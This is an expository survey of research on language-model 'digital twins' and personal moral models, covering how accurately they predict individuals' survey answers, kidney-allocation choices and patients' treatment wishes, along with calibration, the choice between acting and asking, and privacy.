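A language model produces text by calculating how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. The simplest way to shift these probabilities towards one person's answers is to put her data in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The prompt might contain an interview transcript or several hundred of her survey answers, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer as she would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used about 128,000 characters (around 20,000 words) of survey data for each person. The model itself stays the same,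 so she could remove an opinion she no longer holds by deleting a line from the prompt.

Designers can also summarise her data and give the model only the summary, either as a written profile, such as a paragraph on her religious views, or as numbers, such as a score for each of 19 values. A summary may show a pattern that is hard to see in hundreds of separate answers, but it can also lose her exceptions. For example, "cares about animals" is a fair summary of the woman who pays double for eggs, but it leaves out that she makes an exception in weeks when her son needs money.

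Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. It trains the model further on the person's writing or her answers, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make that text more probable. A version called LoRA needs less computing power because it leaves the original model alone and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, so a company could store one adapter for each user. Fine-tuning can use far more text than fits in a prompt, but deleting a single opinion from an adapter is harder than deleting it from a prompt. The model may also learn her style better than her morality, since all her sentences show her style but very few contain a moral judgement.

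*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini et al., 2024) proposes training a language model on a user's writing and other information about her, so that it can infer her values and make them explicit, including values that have shifted over time. She would learn something about herself and could then consider what sort of person she wants to become. This avoids a weakness of the artificial moral advisor from 2017, which relied on the user to describe her own moral criteria. The paper leaves open whether the technology will be good enough.

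A person who uses a model to understand herself better needs it to be accurate about how she differs from other people. A description of her as someone who cares about fairness and dislikes cruelty would be accurate, but it would fit nearly everyone. She would also have trouble noticing errors, because she is relying on the model to find out what her values are.

### Twins tested on general attitudes

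Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built language-model agents of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. They compared the agents' answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, with the participants' own. Peng and colleagues and *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) both report that agents built from interviews matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give 86% for agents that used both interviews and surveys. The paper had a different title in 2024, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, so the two figures probably come from different versions of it.

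Both figures are the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers and the agents matched 68% of all the answers, the score would be 68 / 80 = 85%. Peng and colleagues add that the data are not public, and that the result is hard to evaluate without knowing how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If someone talks about gun control for ten minutes in the interview, a correct answer about gun control shows only that the agent can look up what they said.

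Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025, contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, economic preferences, reasoning and other subjects. Wang, Hunt and colleagues report that language-model twins of these people predicted their answers to held-back questions with an average accuracy of 71.7%. That is about 87.7% of people's own consistency when they answered questions again, which implies a consistency of about 82%.

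Peng and colleagues then gave these twins a much harder test. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, fairness, luxury goods and sharing news, and 1,784 of them did. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart. Accuracy was 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. The researchers also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which would be 1 if the twins captured the differences between people perfectly and 0 if they captured none:

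| Data behind the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model's default answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All answers to the 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving a model two and a half hours of a person's answers reduced its average error from 1.60 points to 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most of that improvement came from demographic facts such as age, religion and party, and the further improvement from the other answers was small and not statistically significant. They did raise the correlation between the model's predictions and people's actual answers from 0.15 to 0.20, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. People's inconsistency in their own answers lowers any such correlation, but probably not nearly enough to explain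 one this low. If the correlation between people's first and second answers to a question were 0.6, a perfect model of their stable views could still reach about 0.77.

In the table, random answers score 63% by this measure. If they also scored 63% on the Twin-2K-500 questions, they would reach about 77% of the benchmark, compared with 87.7% for the twins.

This test may be too hard to show what a personal moral model could do. The 500 questions covered topics such as personality and pricing, which are unlikely to reveal much about how a person judges a luxury handbag. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that twins predicted a person's answers to a personality questionnaire nearly as well from a small set of closely related questions as from everything the person had answered. Twins given only demographic facts did worse. A twin built from a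 woman's moral judgements might therefore do much better on moral questions than the twins in this test did on news and handbags.

Giving a model more text about a person does not make up for a lack of relevant text. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models a person's social-media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, which are all well behind today's strongest.

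### How accuracy and differences come apart

Suppose that five women rate how wrong it is to buy eggs from caged hens, from 1 (fine) to 7 (very wrong), and two models try to predict their ratings. All the numbers are invented:

| | Her rating | Model that always answers 6 | Model that is always 3 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Beth | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Carol | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Dina | 5 | 6 | 2 |
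| Eve | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Accuracy | | 87% | 50% |

The model that always answers 6 is more accurate, but it contains no information about any of the women. The other model gets every difference between them right, and adding 3 to its answers would make them perfect. Wang, Hunt and colleagues similarly point out that, in research, a modest sample of human answers can correct an error that all the twins share, but can't supply information about individuals that the twins' answers don't contain. They also note that shuffling a set of twins' answers among the people they represent would leave the averages unchanged.

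Researchers reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Twin-2K-500 and found that digital twins of individual people could reproduce average human effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. They then chose a subject more favourable to the twins, what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other's views, because a person's party bears directly on the answer. Newer models and richer data improved some measures, but did not reliably improve those that depend on individual differences.

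Correlations can also be confusing because researchers calculate them in two ways. Suppose a generic model rates stealing from a friend 7 for wrongness, breaking a promise 4 and telling a white lie 2, and a woman rates them 6, 5 and 1. Across the three questions, the model's ratings correlate with hers at 0.90, although the model has no data about her. They would correlate well with almost anyone's, because nearly everybody thinks stealing from a friend is worse than telling a white lie. To find out whether a model can tell her apart from other people, researchers have to take one question at a time and correlate the model's predictions for many people with those people's answers.

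Across 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, Zhang and Ma's twins had accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, depending on the model. The correlations across questions for each person were medium to large, but the correlations across people for each question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlation Park and colleagues reported was also calculated across questions.

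The errors are also systematic. In every task, Zhang and Ma's twins tended to guess too low for people with high answers and too high for people with low ones. Di Cursi and colleagues found that their models did best on people near the middle of each personality trait and often stayed close to central values for people at the extremes. A hierarchical model also pulls its estimates for unusual people towards the average, but by a known amount that shrinks as they answer more questions. With a language model, neither the size of the pull nor its shrinking is guaranteed, and the pull needn't be towards the average person. In a scenario about vaccination, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but Zhang and Ma's twins refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time across the five models listed. A person who thinks causing harm by acting is worse than allowing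 it would get a twin that mostly gives the opposite answer to hers.

### Values and moral perceptions

None of these tests was mainly about morality. A person's extraversion or political party can be a clue to her moral views, but two extraverted Democrats may disagree about euthanasia.

Assigning a language model a character easily changes its moral answers. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as assigned characters. This shifted every model's scores by broadly similar amounts, and the most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. But when a model answered repeatedly as the same character, the consistency of its answers varied more than tenfold between models. Someone designing a model of one person should therefore measure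 the test–retest consistency of both the model and the person. The study doesn't show that the shifted scores match any real person's, because the characters were not participants with answers of their own.

In their IndieValueCatalog, Jiang and colleagues (2025) turned real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A language model can then use a person's statements to predict her other answers. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, tried to improve on this with written profiles. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, play 14 sociological experts, each of whom summarised one part of a person's survey answers, and tested the profiles on 480 people from 12 countries.

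With the full profile, the model reproduced 90.8% of a person's answers. That figure measures how well the summary preserved the person's answers, since the experts had already seen them. When the researchers removed everything about one group of values and asked the model to infer it from the rest, accuracy fell to 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for the plain statements. For ethical values and norms, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 67.3%. Someone who buys such a product as "90% accurate" would probably expect it to handle new questions as well.

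The 67.3% is among the highest scores for any group of values, but it is weaker evidence of personalisation than it seems. Wang, Ren and colleagues found that questions on which people mostly agree, such as those about ethical values, were easier to predict. They compare their profiles with other ways of presenting a person's data, not with a model that gives the majority answer for each country. The profiles may well beat that baseline, but the reported results don't show this.

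The comparison shows how much presentation can matter. For Americans' ethical values, the expert profiles scored 66.2% and the plain statements 54.3%, although both used the same survey. A poor result from one prompt therefore doesn't prove that a person's data are useless, because writing them up differently might add 12 points. In Bolivia and India, however, the difference was less than half a point.

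A numerical profile is easier to inspect. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-question survey to score each person on 19 values, relative to that person's own average. For each request for advice, a language model rates every value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). The program multiplies the two numbers and picks the two values with the highest results. Take the woman who might need an operation that would leave her dependent on her daughter, with invented scores:

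| Value | Her score | Relevance to the operation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Caring for people close to her | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Personal safety | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Freedom to act for herself | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The program prompts the model to give advice that fits her care for those close to her and her wish for freedom. It also lists relevant values that she ranks low, so that the model gives them less weight.

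Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on 152 real profiles, chosen to be as different as possible. Another language model rated which values each piece of advice expressed, and the researchers correlated the ranking of those values with the person's own. For Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.13 both with no personal data and with demographic facts. It rose to 0.29 when the prompt contained the whole profile and to 0.37 when it contained only the selected values. Combining the selected values with adapters fine-tuned for each value, rather than for each person, raised it to 0.52. So a model can match a person's values better when given a few relevant facts than when given everything. With all of these methods, the match was weaker for people who care most about achievement, wealth or power, perhaps because these values conflict with the cautious, kind responses the model gives by default.

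These correlations measure whether the advice reflects the profile, which the model had in some form. Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they don't aim to predict what a user would choose. In the woman's case, the selected values don't show which of the two matters more to her, or whether she would mind having a nurse as much as she minds burdening her daughter. The program also treats a situation as involving the same values for everyone, which is false of John, who thinks fairness matters greatly but doesn't apply it to Chinese people. On a scale from 1 to 6, human readers rated the selected values as only 0.19 points more prominent in the personalised advice than in ordinary advice.

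In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used fine-tuning to compare personal models with a shared one. Their data came from 23 trained annotators who had labelled tweets according to whether each expressed or violated care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. The annotators often disagreed. The shared model, based on the older language model BERT, predicted the same label for everyone and got an F1 score of 62.6, where 100 would mean no missed labels and no false ones. Adding a layer with separate settings for each annotator raised the score to 72.8.

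A simpler version stored only each annotator's general leaning towards each label and scored 66.8. About 40% of the gain therefore seems to come from habits like using "no moral content" more often than other people. The rest depended on what the tweet said, which is closer to what a personal moral model needs. But annotators labelled more than 5,000 tweets each on average, and no user of a grocery program will do that. Another limitation is that the task was to recognise moral language in a tweet, and a person can recognise an appeal to purity without thinking purity matters.

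### Predicting one person's kidney choices

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict an individual's moral decisions. It used choices from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients who varied in age, drinking and number of dependants. The researchers put 20 of a person's choices in a prompt and asked eight language models to predict the other 20. They also trained a small neural network and a decision tree on the same 20 choices.

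The examples made almost no difference to the language models as a group. Average accuracy on the choice between two patients was 58.6% without the examples and 58.4% with them. Four models improved and four got worse. The small network, which had no general knowledge about morality, reached 82%, so the 20 choices did contain usable information about the person.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained the same kinds of simple model on everyone's choices together. Those models know nothing about any individual and are therefore a kind of population baseline:

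| Model | Choosing A or B | Choosing A, B or a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Language models given 20 of the person's choices | 51–64% | 43–54% |
| Decision tree trained on everyone | 78% | 64% |
| Decision tree trained on the person's 20 choices | 77% | 71% |
| Small network trained on everyone | 77% | 67% |
| Small network trained on the person's 20 choices | 82% | 76% |

The personal models outperform their pooled counterparts in three of the four comparisons, by 6 to 10 percentage points, and do slightly worse in the fourth. These comparisons are rough because the pooled models learned from 30 choices per person and predicted the last ten, while the personal models predicted the last 20. Still, the results fit Keswani and colleagues' finding that personal models of kidney choices made fewer errors than a language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers.

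The language models also did worse than the pooled models, so a failure to personalise doesn't fully explain their errors. Their default moral judgments also differed from most participants' views. In another experiment with the same kind of case, some models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or other illness, whereas people made exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a different patient in 36% of cases when the researchers described Patient B before Patient A. Fine-tuning Qwen 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the pooled choices raised its accuracy from 58% to 77%, about the same as that of the simple models trained on the same data.

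### Whether personal data help on contested questions

When a moral question divides people evenly, predicting the most common answer is right only half the time, so personal data have the most room to help. Most of the evidence that such data help comes from small models that learn from a person's decisions about one narrow kind of case. These studies have not shown that language models given the data in a prompt have a clear advantage over the most common answer on contested moral questions, and the kidney results are evidence against an advantage.

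That may change with better models. The models in the kidney study date from 2024 and 2025, and include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably the most capable of them, improved the most with the examples, from 58% to 64%. This is only one model's result, but the strongest models of 2026 could probably learn more from 20 choices. ExpertIVS and the study of value profiles also used models from 2025 or earlier.

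Zhang and Ma included some models from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4-Flash, which isn't among the strongest. It reproduced 11 of 16 average effects from psychology experiments, while its predecessor, DeepSeek V3.1, reproduced 7, but it was no more accurate at predicting individuals. This agrees with what Wang, Hunt and colleagues found about newer models. A plausible reason is that training on more text teaches a model more about people in general, but the woman's view of fish isn't in that text. A stronger model can only make better inferences from what she has provided.

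A convincing test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could give a current model a person's answers to some moral questions and have it predict their answers to others on which people split roughly in half. They could then compare its predictions with three baselines: the majority answer, the same model's predictions from demographic facts alone, and its predictions from a stranger's answers. The last baseline is needed because any long list of moral opinions might change the model's responses. If the person's own answers worked no better than a stranger's, the model would not be using them as information about that person.

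### When the person is undecided

In another version of the kidney task, people could toss a coin instead of choosing a patient. They did so across most kinds of case, but language models almost never did. Dickerson and colleagues tried other wordings of the third option, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the third option most often of the models, but far less often than people did.

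Asking a model the same question many times and counting how often its answer changes may not reveal a person's indecision. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each model the same 14 questions 60 times, it departed from the majority choice between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time, depending on the model. The figure for a group of people was 17.3%, but that difference mostly reflects disagreement between people, so it doesn't show that a model of one person should vary more. A model of someone with firm views should give the same answer every time. But if the model is equally consistent for someone who is undecided, repeating the question won't reveal the indecision. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then chose the coin flip nearly every time and frequently produced gibberish.

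After fine-tuning on people's choices, the models did toss coins, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases the person had decided, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had tossed a coin. A hospital that used such a model would often get "undecided" for a patient with a clear view and a confident answer for a patient without one.

Part of the explanation may be that the fine-tuned models learned from everyone at once, while people differ in how often they toss a coin and in which cases. Training the small network on one person's choices instead of everybody's improved it by almost ten points when the coin was available, and by about six when it wasn't. Some of that extra gain could come from learning only how often a person tosses coins. To test whether the models can also predict which cases leave that person undecided, we would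 need to know how many of the person's coin tosses each model predicted correctly, as well as its overall accuracy.

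## Letting the model decide

A surgeon choosing which of two patients gets a kidney can overrule a model's recommendation. But when software matches a whole pool of patients and donors, it isn't practical for a person to judge every pair, so the designers must decide in advance which choices a moral model may make. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues did this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) for kidney exchanges, where patients swap willing but incompatible donors.

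Suppose Ann has blood type A and her husband, who wants to donate a kidney, has type B. Ben and Carl both have type B, and their donors have type A. Ann's husband can donate to Ben or Carl, and the recipient's donor can then donate to Ann. Either way, two people get a kidney and one doesn't. Software that only maximises the number of transplants has no basis for choosing between Ben and Carl, so the result depends on technical details of the program.

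Freedman and colleagues used survey answers to break such ties. They asked 100 people which patient features an allocation policy should consider, and kept the three most popular categories: age, health problems linked to behaviour, and other health problems. Another 289 people then compared every pair of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the 8,092 choices into a score for each type of patient. The scores ranged from 1 for a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank to about 0.003 for a 70-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer.

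The software then runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second considers only matchings of that size and picks the one with the highest total score. The scores can therefore determine the choice between Ben and Carl, but they can never make the software give up two transplants for one high-scoring patient. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because their survey hadn't asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients.

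In simulations of five years of matching, about 61.7% of pairs found a match whether or not the scores were used to break ties. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but with them the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of the change fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, so breaking ties by score can greatly affect the chances of an old, heavy-drinking patient with type O blood.

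The sizes of the scores hardly mattered. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with evenly spaced scores in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the software matched almost the same proportion of each type. The two sets can disagree when patients are grouped. The original scores favour saving the best- and worst-ranked patients over the second and third (1.003 against 0.339), while the evenly spaced scores favour saving the second and third (1.997 against 1.993). But such conflicts seem to have had little effect overall. When a model only breaks ties, errors in its scores may do little harm as long as they leave the order of the patients unchanged.

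These scores represent a group. A participant who thought age shouldn't count contributed 28 of the 8,092 comparisons, but the final ranking still mostly puts the young first. Using group scores is reasonable for a public scheme, because Ben's chance of a kidney shouldn't depend on which surgeon's morality the software models. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend these particular scores for real use, and say patients, donors and doctors would need to help set the scores for a real scheme. A personal model is better suited to a decision that belongs to one person, such as whether to accept an operation.

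### Speaking for a patient

When a patient is unconscious, the hospital usually turns to her family. Under the standard of substituted judgement, relatives should choose what she would choose, even if they would prefer something else. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program to help with this, called the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use a survey of many people about imaginary medical situations to estimate a patient's wishes from her characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, education and religion among these characteristics.

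Critics of population-based predictors objected that a patient's treatment should reflect her own values, and *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes this as a key limitation of such predictors. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a personal version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questions about treatment. Designers could give her answers about treatment more influence than, say, her shopping history by training the model on them more times. If she hadn't left enough material, relatives could supply some after she lost capacity.

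The P4 would predict which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how strongly she would feel about it. It would also predict how she would want others to make the decision, such as whether she would want them to follow her daughter's wishes rather than her own. These extra outputs are useful because "refuse the operation" alone could reflect either a lifelong conviction or a slight leaning.

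The model has to beat a fairly low standard. Earp and colleagues report that relatives predict a patient's choice only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. A 2006 systematic review they cite put the overall accuracy of relatives and other surrogates at 68%. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, acknowledge that they haven't yet completed and formally tested a P4. They report a related test from 2025, in which Georg Starke and colleagues built a predictor with different machine-learning methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, about as good as or better than typical estimates for relatives. Starke and another of its developers, Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the P4, so they had no obvious reason to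 favour the idea. But without a population baseline, 70.6% is not evidence of personalisation. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that a predictor using only basic demographic facts could match relatives, so a P4 would have to beat that predictor too before anyone could attribute its accuracy to the patient's emails.

They also point to the language-model agents built from two-hour interviews, and suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the agents' 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so their raw accuracy is lower and may be close to the review's 68% for relatives.

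Some of the authors have outside interests. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong declares that he founded and owns Patient Preference Predictors, Inc. Julian Savulescu declares advisory roles with the drug company Bayer and the Hevolution Foundation. These interests don't refute their arguments, but they are a good reason to want independent tests.

### Objections to the predictor

Some critics think that accuracy isn't enough, because respecting a patient means deciding on the basis of her reasons, and a machine can't appreciate reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that hospitals don't demand this of relatives. If a man once told his grandson that he wouldn't want treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, the grandson can usefully report this without knowing why. This seems right when the patient has addressed the situation he is now in. But to apply the remark to a different illness, the grandson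 would need to know the reasons for it, and a program would need this information too. The P4 could cite an old email that supports its prediction, and relatives could check the email, but the prediction may not have been based on it.

Patients may also care about how others work out their wishes. A woman might accept a prediction drawn from interviews with her doctor but not one drawn from her Facebook posts, which may show only what she wanted her friends to see. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude sources or refuse the predictor. They add that people also present polished versions of themselves when planning their care with a doctor.

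Another objection is that simpler methods exist. Sharadin points out in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that governments could strongly encourage people to write advance directives, which are instructions for their future care. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of encouragement have had limited success, and that directives often don't cover the situation that arises. This justifies research on alternatives, though the objection would still apply to a patient who is willing to write a directive and only needs help.

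Families might also find it hard to disagree with a machine, since a daughter who remembers her mother's wishes differently would have to argue against a number. Earp and colleagues want people, not the predictor, to keep responsibility for the decision. They suggest that a disagreement could reveal that a relative is following her own wishes, but it could equally reveal that the predictor is wrong. They originally held that a P4 would be useful if it were only somewhat more accurate than relatives, but some critics want a much higher standard if hospitals use it to question relatives or settle disputes between them. That seems fair, because a predictor that is right 71% of the time gives little reason to overrule a daughter who is right 68% of the time, and she may be right in different cases.

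The P4 raises the problem of the target again. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether it should predict what the patient would choose or what best fits her values. In 2026, Earp and colleagues said it should follow her values, so that a morbid fear of needles wouldn't count as a reason to withhold medicine she needs. But they propose to test predictors against the choices of people who can still answer. If someone in the test refuses an injection because she fears needles, a predictor that correctly identifies her deeper values, and so predicts that she would accept, will be marked wrong.

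### When to act and when to ask

A program that acts for a person who is awake has another option, which is to ask her. A simple rule is to act if

(chance of a mismatch) × (cost of a mismatch) < (cost of asking)

A mismatch is an action that she would have rejected. Suppose the program is about to move the egg buyer's pension into a fund that excludes meat producers. It is 90% confident that she would approve. On a scale where interrupting her costs 2, a mistake would cost 50. The expected cost of acting is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 2, so the program should ask. Other decisions come out differently:

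| Decision | Confidence | Cost of a mismatch | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the usual eggs | 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | Act |
| Move the pension | 90% | 50 | 5 | 2 | Ask |
| Move the pension | 98% | 50 | 1 | 2 | Act |

For the pension, the program should act only if the chance of a mismatch is below 2/50, or 4%. The same model can therefore be good enough for groceries but not for the pension, even if it is equally accurate about both.

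The rule assumes that asking reliably prevents the mistake. Often it only makes the mistake less likely, because she may be tired or someone else has to answer for her. Asking is then worth the cost of a mismatch multiplied by the reduction in its probability. If a phone call to her daughter would reduce the chance of a mismatch from 10% to 8%, it would save 0.02 × 50 = 1 on average, which is less than the call's cost of 2. If a mismatch would cost 1,000, as it might for an operation, the same call would save 20 on average, and the hospital should make it.

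When nobody can answer, the program should compare the harm of the two possible mistakes. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that an unconscious patient would refuse an operation. Suppose also that operating against her wishes has a harm of 50, and withholding an operation she wanted has a harm of 100. The expected harm is 0.6 × 50 = 30 if the hospital operates and 0.4 × 100 = 40 if it doesn't, so it should operate even though the model predicts that she would refuse. But a woman who dreads dependence more than death would reverse the two harm ratings. These ratings are part of her morality, so if the hospital or a software company sets them, the decision may not be hers even when the prediction is accurate.

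The rule also needs calibrated confidence. A model is calibrated if it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Suppose a model reports 98% confidence about the pension but is right in only 85% of such cases. The program would calculate an expected cost of 1 and act, although the true expected cost is 7.5. Earp and colleagues warned in 2024 that language models can produce confident text regardless of how likely it is to be correct. They want a P4 to calculate and report its uncertainty before any hospital uses one.

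Calibration is hardest to check for serious decisions, where it matters most. In a test of 50 cases, a model that is right 98% of the time will make about one mistake. A model that is right 94% of the time, which isn't enough to move the pension, will make at most one mistake in about a fifth of such tests. Reliable results would take hundreds of serious decisions by the same person, and few people make that many. Designers could pool results from many users, but a model can be calibrated on average but still overconfident about people with unusual values.

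### From survey questions to real decisions

Even a well-tested model may fail when the choice is real. Earp and colleagues accept that people don't always act as they say they would in an imaginary situation, partly because they want to make a good impression. A patient might say in a survey that she would never accept life on a ventilator, then accept it when the alternative is death next week. Relatives and advance directives can fail in the same way.

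Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. Researchers could give the predictor only earlier data and compare its output with what these patients say. This would be a much better test than another survey. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a serious illness can change a person's values, and what she says after recovering may differ from what she would have said before.

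In real decisions, the facts are also less neatly laid out than in a survey. A survey might describe a patient as "dependent on her daughter: yes". In a hospital, the relevant facts may be scattered through a long file, where one nurse has noted that the daughter has a bad back and another that she has just taken a new job. Someone has to notice that these facts matter before weighing them, and a model fitted to tidy comparisons hasn't been trained to do that.

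Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, found the same gap in the way researchers test language models. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the models' moral competence:

| What the tests did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Used fixed cases | 66 |
| Used artificial dilemmas | 37 |
| Used cases from real-world sources | 14 |
| Tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information | 3 |
| Gave the model raw information instead of a prepared case | 1 |

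Nearly all of the tests gave the model the morally relevant features, so it didn't have to find them itself. Most compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, and only 13 tested whether users can steer a model towards a different moral outlook. These papers are about moral competence in general, so they are indirect evidence about personal models. But a program that follows the act-or-ask rule has to recognise when a missing fact could change the verdict, and only three of the papers tested anything like this ability.

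Designers can reduce the risk by limiting a model to the kind of decision it has evidence about, as Freedman and colleagues did when they refused to use their scores to weigh one patient against two. They could also run a new model silently for a few months, recording what it would have done while the person makes her own choices. This would work for groceries and some medical decisions by conscious patients, but it can't directly test the model on the rare decision the hospital most wants help with.

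### How the model changes the person

Once a model starts to act or advise, it can affect the morality it is supposed to match. O'Neill and colleagues point out that an assistant might unintentionally shift its user's core values. It might also keep them from changing. If a program always buys the eggs its user once chose, she no longer has to consider whether to buy fish instead, so she may change less than she would have on her own.

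Either effect makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a woman and her model disagree about 15 cases in 100. After a year of following its advice, she agrees with it on ten of them. Outcome fidelity has risen from 85% to 95%, although the model hasn't changed. To detect this, designers could leave a random sample of decisions entirely to her and see whether her choices drift towards the model's only in areas where it advises her. Some of that drift might be welcome, for instance if the advice gave her facts she lacked, so she would need to review the changes and say which she endorses.

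Someone who lets the model decide may also end up with moral beliefs that she can't justify. In O'Neill and colleagues' example, Flora eats the chicken her grandmother cooked because the assistant recommends it. Even if that is the right choice by Flora's own values, she may not see that accepting the meal shows respect and gratitude. Some philosophers think that an action has full moral worth only if the person understands why it is right. A practical drawback is that Flora will be no better prepared for the next family dinner.

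O'Neill and colleagues accept that deferring to another person on a moral question may be permissible when little is at stake or when that person is better placed to apply shared values. They doubt that this extends to software, because nobody can hold it responsible for its advice as they can a friend. Deferring to a personal model is partly defensible, because a user who follows an accurate one is deferring to her own values rather than a stranger's. But she usually can't confirm that it is accurate, and an accurate verdict without reasons still wouldn't help her understand it. This lack of understanding matters less when the patient is unconscious and can't form a judgement of her own.

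Many potential users seem to want limits of this kind. Of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 13 thought AI could be useful there, but 17 wanted cautious use with considerable human oversight.

### Who else could use the model

A good personal moral model also reveals a lot about the person it models. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a landlord who wants to know whether a tenant respects property, and someone who wants to know whether his fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is acceptable. Employers, divorce lawyers and the police might want similar information, and a government could use it to find dissidents. In the past, people could learn about someone's morality only in fragments, from what she said and did. A model combines those fragments and can also predict answers she has never given, so anyone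 who steals it can question it about subjects she has avoided in public.

Earp and colleagues note that a hospital or a user could run an openly available language model on a local computer, so that private messages wouldn't have to leave it. They would also ask for the patient's consent while she can still give it. But her emails include the words of other people, who haven't consented. A company could also use patterns across its users to guess the opinions of someone who has never used the product. If most users who hold five particular opinions also hold a sixth, the company could guess that a person with the first five holds the sixth too. Keeping a patient's model on her own computer protects her data but doesn't prevent such guesses about her.

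Protecting privacy works against accuracy. Rare, intimate evidence, such as what a woman wrote after her father's death, may be the best guide to how she would judge an operation, but it is also what she would least like a stranger to read. A grocery program doesn't need that evidence, so designers could give each program only the part of the model that its task requires.

### An advisor that asks questions

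*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) argues that a moral advisor should inspire its users instead of commanding them. In the paper's example, Rahij can either tell Sonja that it is raining or point at the window so that she sees for herself. If she takes his word for it and then finds out that he is unreliable, she loses her reason to believe it, whereas if she has looked out of the window, his reliability no longer matters.

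Landes and colleagues prefer a moral advisor that does more than give instructions. Someone who only follows instructions may behave well, but her motives stay the same, and she will go back to her old habits if she loses the advisor. She may even get worse at moral reasoning through lack of practice, as people who always use satellite navigation can lose their sense of direction. This risk is plausible, though the evidence about navigation doesn't show how quickly moral skills would fade or whether delegating a few purchases would matter.

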